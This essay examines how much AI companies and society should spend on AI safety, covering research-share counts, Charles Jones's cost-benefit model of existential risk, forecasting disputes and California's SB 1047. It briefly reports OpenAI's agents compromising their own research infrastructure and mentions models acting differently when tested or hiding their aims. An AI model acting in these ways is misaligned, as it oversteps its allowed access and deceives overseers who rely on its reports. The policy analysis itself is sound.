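Published research is easier to count than staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The author used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then sorted the items into safety and non-safety and fitted a curve to show how the safety share of each company's output had changed over time.

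OpenAI's safety share rose, and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. Anthropic's fell, in what the author calls a "very robust downwards trend". This was the biggest surprise in the data, given Anthropic's reputation as the most safety-minded of the three. The author concludes that this reputation comes mostly from what the company was doing around 2023.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on a separate website, which the count left out. The author admits that the safety share may not have changed, and that people working on products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may just be publishing more. The trend is good evidence that Anthropic writes about more subjects than it once did, but weak evidence that it has cut back on safety.

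Counting papers has other problems. Companies seldom publish the research that improves their best models, since rivals would copy it, so the counts overstate safety's share of the work. DeepMind's count is also biased in the other direction, because the company publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with frontier models. Every item counts the same, whether it took a weekend or two years. The 1 to 3 percent that Bengio and colleagues quote has some of these weaknesses too, and it describes the whole field, most of which is far from the frontier.

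### What counts as safety work

Suppose a company employs 1,000 people in research, divided as in the table below. The numbers are invented. The last column gives the company's safety share if it counts the group in that row and all the groups above it.

| Group | Staff | Safety share so far |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 30 | 3% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 20 | 5% |
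| Filters and monitoring against misuse | 60 | 11% |
| Security of models and code | 40 | 15% |
| Training models to follow instructions and behave well | 200 | 35% |
| Everything else | 650 | not counted |

A strict critic would give this company 3 percent, but the company could claim 35 percent and announce that it had met the one-third target without hiring anyone or changing anyone's work. The claim wouldn't be a lie, since each of those groups does prevent some harm. Z.ai's December answer included most of the categories in a table like this one.

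Real cases are no clearer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents compromised its research infrastructure, and the company shut down part of its training system and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that between July 20 and August 6, most of the training experiments on its Astra models, measured by chips used, were meant to test safety and security improvements. OpenAI could fairly record those chip-hours as safety work, but a skeptic could reply that the company was repairing its equipment to resume training Astra. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them determines whether safety work made up most of Astra's training experiments in those weeks.

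Charitable money is similarly hard to count. When the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI whether it had a plan to keep advanced AI controllable, OpenAI's answer included an initial commitment of $25 billion from its nonprofit foundation. That money is for curing diseases as well as making society more resilient to AI, and OpenAI didn't say in its answer how much goes to each. Someone adding up safety spending would get very different totals depending on how much of the commitment they counted.

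The more basic objection underlying these disputes is that much safety work also makes models more capable, or at least easier to sell. A company could therefore meet the one-third rule with work that improves its product but gives the public little it wouldn't have had anyway.

This is a good objection to counting everything, but useful work can still be safety work, as training a model to follow instructions is. Companies already have a commercial reason to pay for such training, though, so a spending rule is most useful where that reason is weak. One example is research on whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, because a customer would rarely notice the difference. Of the problems on Bengio and colleagues' list, progress on honesty and robustness would probably sell best, while methods for estimating risk to society would hardly sell at all.

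One option is to count only safety work that a company wouldn't do for profit. This would deal with relabeling in principle, but no outsider can observe what a company would have done otherwise. Also, if customers started to demand safer models, the company would do more safety work but its official share would fall, because the new work would be profitable and so wouldn't count.

It would be more practical for companies to publish each category separately and let readers work out the total. The Future of Life Institute moved in this direction by asking companies to distinguish immediate product safety from more fundamental research. If a company used the same categories every year, and an outsider checked a sample of the assignments, relabeling would show up as a sudden jump in one category and a matching drop in another. Readers could still dispute the level of safety spending, but changes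 from year to year would be informative.

### Whether the field could use the money

OpenAI's $6.4 billion would come to $32 million a year for each of its roughly 200 safety staff. No research group could triple its staff every year and keep its standards, and there are few experienced safety researchers in the world. Critics of a fixed share can reasonably say that most of the money would be wasted or go to ordinary AI researchers with new job titles.

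Rapid budget growth makes this worse. Suppose a company spends 3 percent of its research budget on safety and wants to reach a third in two years, while the total budget grows as fast as OpenAI's did between 2024 and 2025. The share would grow elevenfold and the budget sixfold, so safety spending would have to rise about 67-fold.

But most of a frontier research budget probably goes on chips, and safety research can use a lot of chips without employing many people. A shortage of computing power held up the Superalignment team's projects. The $32 million per person is therefore less absurd than it looks, since capability researchers also direct very large amounts of compute.

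There is some evidence of demand for funding outside the companies too. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had received more than 1,000 applications for a $2 million program of grants for research on AI and mental health. That is less than $2,000 per application, so the program must have turned down most applicants. Some of the proposals may have been poor, and a similar call for research on controlling advanced AI might not get the same response, because AI control is a much smaller field than mental health, with fewer trained researchers.

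Bengio and colleagues also suggest prizes and advance market commitments, which let funders spend money without first finding the right people to hire. A prize goes to whoever solves a problem. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy something, such as a reliable test for deception, if someone develops it. Both pay only for results, so a funder can announce a large sum and lose nothing if nobody succeeds. They work best when a solution is easy to recognize, which it often isn't in alignment research, where a method that appears to work on today's models may fail on stronger ones.

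The companies also caused part of the shortage themselves. OpenAI had a team that wanted to do this work and lost many of its members in 2024. A company that can't keep its safety researchers has a weak case for saying there are too few to spend money on.

These replies support raising the share in steps, not moving to a third in a single year, and Bengio and colleagues set no timetable. An unspent safety budget would also be informative, because the company would have to explain what it had tried to fund and why that had failed.

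### Diminishing returns

Even if the field could use the money, later dollars would probably do less good than earlier ones, because researchers tend to start with the most promising projects.

This example assumes that every doubling of safety spending across the industry cuts the probability of a catastrophe by a tenth. Nobody knows the true figure, which could be much larger or close to zero. The example starts with safety at 3 percent of research budgets and a 10 percent chance that AI eventually takes control from people, the low end of the estimate Hinton gave CBS News. The first doubling, to 6 percent of budgets, lowers the chance to 9 percent. Reaching a third of budgets takes about three and a half doublings and lowers the chance to 6.9 percent. The last doubling, from a sixth of research spending to a third, lowers it by only 0.8 of a percentage point.

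So the last doubling costs more than five times as much as the first and achieves less. It may still be worth the money. Anyone who takes Hinton's estimate seriously would probably give up a sixth of the industry's research budget to cut the risk of losing control of AI by almost one percentage point, but someone who thinks that risk is one in a million would not. The fraction of the budget alone can't settle the question, because the answer depends on how large the danger is and how much people would pay to reduce it.

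Returns may not diminish smoothly, either. Bengio and colleagues think some of these problems need breakthroughs. Half a solution to controlling a superhuman system might be worth very little, and in that case the money that completes it is the most valuable. They also admit they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. Their case for spending more rests on how little anyone had tried, which is quite a good argument at 1 to 3 percent but gets weaker as spending rises.

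For the same reason, a third is easier to defend as a call to spend more on safety than as an exact target. The best split puts each extra dollar where it does the most good, and that split need not be the same at every company or in every year. But if the measured shares are even roughly right, companies could multiply their safety effort several times before it mattered whether the right share was 25 percent or 40 percent.

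### When agents do the research

Headcounts were always a crude measure of effort, and they are getting worse as AI does more of the research itself. According to OpenAI, AI agents in its research organization worked less in total than its human staff until June 2026. By mid-August they were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, which means that people supplied only about a quarter of the working time. (An agent's workday isn't necessarily worth as much as a person's, and people still set the priorities.)

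If 100 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers work on safety, safety has a 10 percent share by headcount. But if each safety researcher keeps one agent busy all day and each of the others keeps five busy, safety gets 200 workdays of effort a day and everything else gets 5,400. Safety's share of the effort is then 3.6 percent, while its share in a count like Olson's would still be 10 percent.

The one-third rule accounts for this better than a headcount does, because agents cost money. The median researcher at OpenAI now uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year of 250 days. The heaviest tenth of users each use more than $7,000 worth a day, or over $1.7 million a year. This use would appear in a research budget and in a log of computing power, even if it never appeared on a staff list.

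Agents also weaken the argument that the field can't absorb more money. A safety team that can't find people to hire can buy more agents instead, and OpenAI expects that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. But for now, people still have to supervise the agents. Of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. A team that bought thousands of agents without adding people to review their work would soon have more results than it could check.

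It is also unclear whether agents will help safety as much as they help everything else. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts doubt progress on alignment would match the acceleration in capabilities, and OpenAI says it can't assume it would. One reason for doubt is that capability research often has a clear score. An agent can try a change, measure whether the model got better at mathematics, and try again overnight. It is much harder to measure whether a model has become more honest or only better at looking honest. If agents speed up capability research more than safety research, equal spending would no longer buy equal progress, and a company that wanted safety to keep up would have to spend more on it than on capabilities.

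## Spending in proportion to risk: Charles Jones's calculation

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, tried to calculate how much to spend on reducing AI risk, whereas OpenAI's fifth and the one-third rule of Bengio and colleagues were simply chosen. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) treats protection against AI as something a society buys. How much it should buy depends on how big the danger is, how well the spending works and how much people value their lives. This approach expresses in dollars principle 21 of the Asilomar list, which asks for effort in line with expected impact.

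Jones concludes that in most of the cases he considers, the United States could justify spending at least 1 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) on reducing the risk. Gilson (2026), in an article for the business school, puts that at more than $310 billion a year. Jones kept this conclusion in the published chapter. The detailed results come from a version dated March 2025, and he repeated them in a talk that August.

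### The price of a small risk

Government economists routinely put a price on small risks of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. The $10 million is called the value of a statistical life. It is the sum of many small payments for small reductions in risk, not the amount anyone would pay to escape certain death. Economists estimate it from everyday choices, such as what people pay for car safety features or how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

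Jones values a statistical life at $10 million, which is now on the low side. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. American GDP per person is about $85,000, so removing that risk for everyone would be worth more than the country produces in a year. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this would justify spending roughly 5 percent of GDP a year, provided the spending removes the whole risk.

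This uses the figure at the edge of its usual range. EPA notes that its rules typically change a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, which is about what a 1 percent risk spread over ten years comes to. A 10 percent risk is far outside that range, and simple multiplication would have everyone paying $1 million, which the average earner doesn't have.

Whether to use the figure at all is also a political choice. Feldscher reported in January that the EPA would stop calculating the economic value of better health when setting limits on air pollution (*EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, 2026).

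Jones at first thought the question about AI was too open-ended for standard economics, but he found a starting point in the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans lost nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. If the risk from AI is at least that large, a similar sacrifice seems reasonable. Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, and he admits there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. The pandemic was also a short emergency, whereas spending on AI would continue for a decade or more. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's work, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) adds that people who stayed home mostly reduced their own risk, while a country that pays to make AI safer protects the whole world and gets only part of the benefit.

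### Consumption or safety

Jones imagines a typical person who divides an income between consumption and mitigation, meaning anything that makes extinction less likely. After perhaps ten years, the danger either strikes or passes. If it passes, the person lives out a normal life. Spending more on mitigation leaves less to consume now but improves the person's chance of surviving.

The person should keep moving money into mitigation until the last dollar does as much good there as it would in consumption. Write c for consumption, x for mitigation, δ for the risk of extinction, and V for what the rest of life is worth today. Then the best split satisfies

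u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

The left side is marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much one more dollar of mitigation lowers the risk, and multiplying by V gives the worth of that reduction. Now multiply both sides by x and divide them by u′(c) × c. The left side becomes x/c, the ratio of mitigation to consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to mitigation, this ratio is s/(1 − s), and the right side splits into three parts:

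s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum, which means that a 1 percent increase in spending would lower a risk of 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. For the risk itself he takes 1 percent over two decades. He measures the value of life in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 worth of goods and services a year, so $10 million is about 180 years of consumption. The result is

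0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and because the share is small, s is also about 1.8 percent of GDP. In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal". By March he had softened this to "could be optimal".

### What the full model gives

Effectiveness and risk both change as spending grows, so Jones replaces the fixed numbers with a curve. On this curve, some risk remains however much people spend, and the rest shrinks with diminishing returns as spending rises. He also runs ten million simulations, drawing each main input at random from a range.

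| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no mitigation | 1% | 0 to 2% | Judgment, meant to be conservative |
| Share of that risk that money could remove | 50% | 0 to 100% | Guess |
| Part of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% | Guess |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | Studies of what people pay for safety |
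| Years until the danger strikes or passes | 10 | 5 to 20 | Judgment about the pace of AI |

In the baseline case, the best share of GDP to spend is 15.8 percent every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the risk starts at 0.5 percent, the best share is 8.3 percent. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, it is 5.9 percent. These figures count only people alive today, and adding one future generation of the same size raises the baseline share to 29.5 percent. Across the simulations, the best share averaged 8.1 percent, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs.

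The best amount to spend was zero in 33 percent of the runs. This happens when even the first dollar of mitigation costs more than it is worth, and Jones gives an approximate test for it. He starts with what people would pay to eliminate the removable part of the risk. In the baseline, a person aged 40 will have about 30 years left when the danger arrives, and Jones values those years at about 120 years of consumption. The removable risk is half of the 1 percent starting risk, so eliminating it is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. He multiplies this by the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5) and by the number of years (10). If the result is below 1, society should spend nothing. The baseline gives 3, but a starting risk of 0.1 percent would give 0.3, and mitigation that worked a fifth as well would give 0.6.

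So, unlike principle 21, the formula doesn't scale effort to expected loss alone. If money can't reduce a danger, the formula sets mitigation spending at zero, however grave the danger is. The sensible response might then be not to build the technology, but Jones assumes in this paper that AI will be developed.

### The cost of all ten years

Jones's baseline result doesn't fit the value of life he starts from. His August 2025 slides assume that spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person, but a year's GDP costs each person about $85,000. The spending would therefore cost more than the reduction is worth, yet his baseline result is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, which adds up to more than a year and a half of GDP.

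The units in Jones's equations don't match. The equations count the benefits of ten years of spending but only one year of its cost, because they measure the value of life in multiples of a single year's consumption. Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. In the test for zero spending, it removes the factor of 10, leaving 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. This is below 1, so the right amount to spend at the baseline is nothing.

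The table shows how much this matters with Jones's other baseline inputs unchanged. The entries for risks of 5 and 10 percent apply his equations to cases he does not report.

| Extinction risk with no mitigation | Best share of GDP a year, Jones's equations | Best share counting all ten years' cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | about 33% | 8.3% |
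| 10% | about 40% | 15.8% |

With the correction, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent, or about 1.7 percent using the Department of Transportation's value of life. Most of the simulated runs would justify no spending, since none of them started from a risk above 2 percent. The simpler estimate of justified spending also falls, to a total of 1.8 percent of one year's GDP. Spread over two decades, that is 0.09 percent a year, or about $28 billion.

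Jones's large numbers still hold if we accept the usual expert estimates of the risk. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and at those levels the corrected share is between 8 and 16 percent of GDP. But his claim that even a 1 percent risk justifies spending on this scale holds only if spending reduces the risk more effectively than he assumed. It may well do so, since a year's GDP is about $31 trillion and nobody knows what the first few billion dollars would achieve in a field this small. His baseline also leaves out rapid growth from AI, which would raise the justified share because richer people put a higher value on their lives.

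### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Jones's calculation matters less if the probability that goes into it is meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on any of the published estimates, because governments have to justify costly decisions to people who disagree. They accept forecasts of elections and wars, and do not object to academics or companies forecasting extinction.

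An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents involving similar drivers. AI has never caused an extinction, and the events that people use as substitutes, such as the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species, provide little evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Physical theory can sometimes make up for a lack of cases, but no theory does this for AI. Astronomers, for example, have never observed a civilization-ending asteroid impact, but they can estimate the chance of one from thousands of small impacts because they know how size relates to frequency.

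That leaves personal judgment, and the judgments differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which the participants tried to change each other's minds about existential risks. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median forecasting expert, from a group with strong records on other questions, put it at 0.38 percent. With Jones's other inputs and the cost of all ten years, 3 percent would justify spending about 2.7 percent of GDP a year and 0.38 percent would justify nothing. (Both are risks by 2100, so the risk over one decade would be lower.)

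Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't show whose estimates are right. They compare two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an estimate below 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that detecting the difference would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. They warn specifically against cost-benefit analysis, in which even a 1 percent chance of losing billions of lives would justify drastic policies on almost no evidence.

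Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who refuse to give numbers are forecasting anyway. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk, and asks by how much. She defends giving probabilities for unusual events with the example of Ukraine. Before Russia invaded on February 24, 2022, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of an invasion at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on February 11, when some commentators were still writing that it would not happen.

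The Ukraine example doesn't meet the main objection, because countries have invaded each other many times and the forecasters found out within weeks whether they were right. Hickman has a stronger argument when she says that a government has to divide its money between asteroids, climate change and AI somehow. Spending nothing on AI risk also relies on an estimate that the risk is small or that nothing can be done about it. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point, asking whether policies shouldn't also be "on balance helpful even if the risk is high".

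Jones's model starts from the risk with no mitigation. Another reader objected that this baseline is unclear, because companies try to make their products controllable as a normal part of developing them. With carbon emissions, by contrast, a forecaster can at least describe what would happen if nobody tried to cut them. Two people could agree about everything AI companies will do and still disagree about Jones's starting risk if only one of them counts ordinary product testing as mitigation.

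Even without settling the probability of extinction, we can use the value of a statistical life to calculate how much a given budget would have to lower the risk to be worth its cost. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a May 2026 talk, Jones (2026) called it easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of American GDP, about $100 billion a year, on safety. At $10 million a life, that spending would have to save 10,000 statistical lives to break even. In a country of 340 million people, that means lowering extinction risk by about 0.003 percentage points. Ten years of such spending would have to lower the risk by 0.03 points, for example from 1 percent to 0.97 percent.

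People who put the risk at 5 percent or at 0.5 percent could find that worthwhile, but someone who puts it at one in a million could not, because even eliminating the risk would not be enough. The test still requires a judgment about what the money would achieve, and there is hardly any evidence on that. But funders can apply it to one project at a time, and to do so they must state what they expect for their money. A numerical limit on risk, like those for nuclear plants, avoids putting a price on lives but still requires an estimate of the probability.

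### When the benefits justify the danger

Jones's spending model leaves out what people would gain from AI. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asked what chance of extinction would be worth taking for those gains. He supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in the United States historically, but might kill everyone.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction (economists call this log utility), very large gambles make sense. With a 1 percent extinction risk for each year of use, people would want to run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry about a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. At 2 percent a year, they would not want to use it at all. Both risk figures are well within the range of what experts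 believe.

Most economists assume that satisfaction levels off faster than log utility implies. Jones measures how fast with a number called risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. In a second version of the model, with a single risk at the moment of adoption, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is 4.9 percent when risk aversion is 2 and 1.9 percent when it is 3. Infinite wealth raises these limits only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent, because someone who already lives well gains little from consuming more.

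Longer life changes the result much more. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the limits with 10 percent growth would rise to 29.0 and 26.5 percent. Longer life has this effect because extra years don't lose their appeal the way extra possessions do. To an individual, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are both death, so a person might accept more of one risk to escape the other. Many people would object that the end of humanity is worse than the same number of separate deaths, and Jones acknowledges that this could call for lower limits.

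These limits apply to a choice between adopting AI now, at its present risk, and never adopting it, so they don't justify spending less on safety. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while the risk can still be lowered. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of pausing for safety work and economic growth without advanced AI, and finds that these weaken the case for accepting high risks.

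In Jones's example, AI lowers the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, so delaying it by a year means that about an extra half a percent of the population dies. Leaving lost growth aside, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. Even someone prepared to accept a 25 percent risk of extinction should want a delay that lowers the risk by this much.

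The benefits may also arrive later than the dangers. In a 2026 working paper with the same title as the May talk, Jones argues that large gains in growth won't come until AI can do nearly every task, because the tasks that still need people hold up the rest. A criminal could do great damage sooner by using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to break into a single bank network or virology laboratory.

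### What a company leaves out

In his August 2025 slides, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are less risk-averse than other people. If so, the founder of an AI company might sincerely accept a 33 percent chance of disaster for everyone when most people would accept no more than 2 percent. Even a company led by cautious people would spend too little on reducing the risk, because most of the harm would fall on others.

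Suppose a company could lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000 by spending $1 billion on safety. For the 340 million people in the United States, that is 3,400 statistical lives, worth $34 billion. Now count only what the company itself stands to lose. If it is worth $1 trillion, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing everything costs it $10 million. Adding the lives of 5,000 employees brings the total to $10.5 million. The project is worth 34 times its cost to the country, but the company gets back about one cent on the dollar. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

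Economists call the harm an activity does to others, such as factory smoke, an external cost. Courts can make companies pay for some external costs after the fact, and negligence law expects a company to weigh the harm it might do to others against the cost of preventing it. But a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and an extinction would leave no one to sue or be sued.

The prisoner's dilemma between AI companies makes this worse. Jones told Gilson that each laboratory can reason that it might be safer than its rivals, "so I should be part of the race". A company that thinks this way assumes most of the danger will exist whatever it does, so it sees little to gain from its own caution.

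Chevalier argues that governments have the same problem on a larger scale. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so if its government counts only American lives, it ignores about 96 percent of the benefit of making AI safer. Smaller countries have even more reason to let others pay. Worse, she argues, if one country holds back its AI industry, others may take more risks to win the business, and poorer countries have the most to gain from doing so.

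Jones's result is hard to use as a yardstick for a company because it is an amount for a whole society to spend, and he doesn't divide it among the companies whose models create the risk. The spending could be split according to their share of computing power or how dangerous their models are, or taxpayers could cover it.

Jones suggests taxing GPUs and using the revenue to fund safety research. The tax would make computing power more expensive, so companies would probably buy less of it and develop AI more slowly. It would also pay for research that no company has a reason to fund. A 10 percent tax would raise $100 billion a year if annual GPU sales were $1 trillion.

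However, the tax would be the same for a chip that runs safety experiments as for one that trains a more dangerous model, so it would give a company no reason to use its chips more carefully. An ideal tax would rise with the danger of each project, but someone would have to estimate that danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would apply again. A refund for chips used in safety work would be simpler, but it would encourage companies to relabel other work as safety work. A tax in one country could also lead companies to build their data centers elsewhere. Even so, a uniform tax could be better than none, because the price of a chip now includes nothing for the risk.

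### Current spending

Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". He is almost certainly right under any version of his calculation that calls for any spending. OpenAI's whole research and development budget for 2025 was roughly $19 billion. One percent of GDP is about 16 times that, and even the corrected version of his simplest estimate, $28 billion a year, is larger.

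Actual spending, in the United States or worldwide, is much less clear. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post, puts the gap at a factor of more than 1,000. Given the post's lower figure of $290 billion a year, current spending would be below $290 million, which is probably too low if work inside companies counts. Anthropic reported that safety took 6 percent of its research computing in one week of 2026. If OpenAI had devoted the same share of its 2025 research budget to safety, it alone would have spent more than $1 billion. A few companies at that level would bring the total to several billion dollars, still far below Jones's $100 billion.

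Mitigation in Jones's sense includes more than research grants, which matters because safety researchers couldn't usefully absorb $100 billion next year. The 4 percent of GDP in the Covid comparison was output that people gave up, and Jones's list of possible strategies includes slowing down and concentrating on narrower AI, such as AI for medical research. If an AI company delayed a model for safety reasons and lost $10 billion in revenue, the lost revenue would count toward the total, although it would never appear in a safety budget.

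Spending on asteroid defense gives some idea of how much people will actually pay to avoid extinction. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on this from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. She rounds the total up to $3 billion and guesses that the work halved the danger, which would lower the risk to Americans by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. The spending would then have saved about 4,000 statistical lives at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones values the life of a person with 30 years left to live.

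Uncertainty about the probability can't explain most of that gap, because scientists understand asteroids far better than they understand AI. The method also works. In 2022, NASA changed the path of an asteroid big enough to destroy a city. The public isn't opposed either. In a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defense. Chevalier suspects that voters find very small probabilities hard to judge and that countries leave the expense to each other. She expects both problems to be worse with AI. As of September 2025, when she wrote, the president and Congress had maintained spending on asteroid defense in the 2026 budgets but cut spending on AI risk.

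## Reasonable care in law: California's SB 1047

Under negligence law, people who carelessly injure others can owe them damages, and the care they must take grows with the harm they could do. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the state civil code's general duty of ordinary care when it analyzed Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 attempt to spell out what such a duty means for frontier AI. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

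### The barge and the formula

The best-known statement of how much care is enough comes from a case about a barge, the Anna C, that sank with a cargo of flour. In January 1944, a tug's crew was moving barges in New York Harbor when a row of six broke loose. The Anna C drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had left the evening before.

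The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving her unattended. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the injury she would do if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if it skips a precaution and

B < P × L

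Hand put no numbers into his formula, but he explained how the duty varies. An attendant matters more in a storm or a crowded harbor, but the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Suppose an AI developer is about to release a model that could help criminals shut down a power grid. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that this will happen and cause $100 billion in damage, so the expected loss is $100 million. A $30 million filter would halve the chance, preventing $50 million in expected losses, so reasonable care requires it. Three more months of testing would remove the remaining risk but cost $400 million in lost sales. That is far more than the remaining $50 million in expected losses, so the developer may skip the testing. If the attack would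 cause $1 trillion in damage, however, the testing would prevent $500 million in expected losses, and reasonable care would require it too.

This is close to principle 21 of the Asilomar list, and it applies the kind of reasoning Jones used for a whole society to a single company. It also counts harm to outsiders in full, which a company's own accounts don't. But it requires an estimate of the probability of harm, so it gives no clear answer when informed estimates differ widely.

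### When a whole industry is careless

An AI company could be as careful as its rivals and still be negligent under the reasoning Hand gave in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), 15 years before the barge case. Two tugs without reliable radios missed storm warnings and lost two barges of coal. According to Casebriefs, four other tugs on the route had working radios and avoided the storm. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He said that courts decide what care the law requires, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

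AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma in which each may drop a safety test to keep up with the others. Even if every developer drops the test, a court can still find them all negligent.

But the radios already existed, and other tugs were using them. A court can tell a lagging industry to adopt a precaution that works, but it can hardly blame a company for lacking one that nobody has invented. Much of what frontier AI needs has not been invented yet, including a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its aims.

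### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

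SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure the developer could shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards. The bill would also have required a yearly outside audit from 2026 and an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior executive, and it would have given the company 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

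To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive". Courts could start by comparing a developer's protocol with its rivals', but under the rule from *The T.J. Hooper*, the developer couldn't excuse a poor protocol by pointing to others just as bad.

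The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of compute, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million. These penalties applied if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or if it created an imminent threat to public safety. A negligence suit normally requires that someone has already suffered harm.

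### From assurance to care

Earlier versions of the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Opponents said this meant proving that no possible use of a model could end in catastrophe, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible". Brookings, a think tank, called this a misrepresentation, because under the bill reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". In August 2024 legislators replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", and Brookings thinks the misreading probably contributed to the change.

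The amendment changed the standard from assurance, which depends on what a developer knows about its model, to care, which depends on what the developer did. Suppose a company runs every test its engineers can think of and the results are ambiguous. It may well have taken reasonable care, but it has no assurance that the model is safe. This situation is common at the frontier, where testers struggle to find out everything a model can do, so the amendment relaxed the standard where the danger is hardest to judge.

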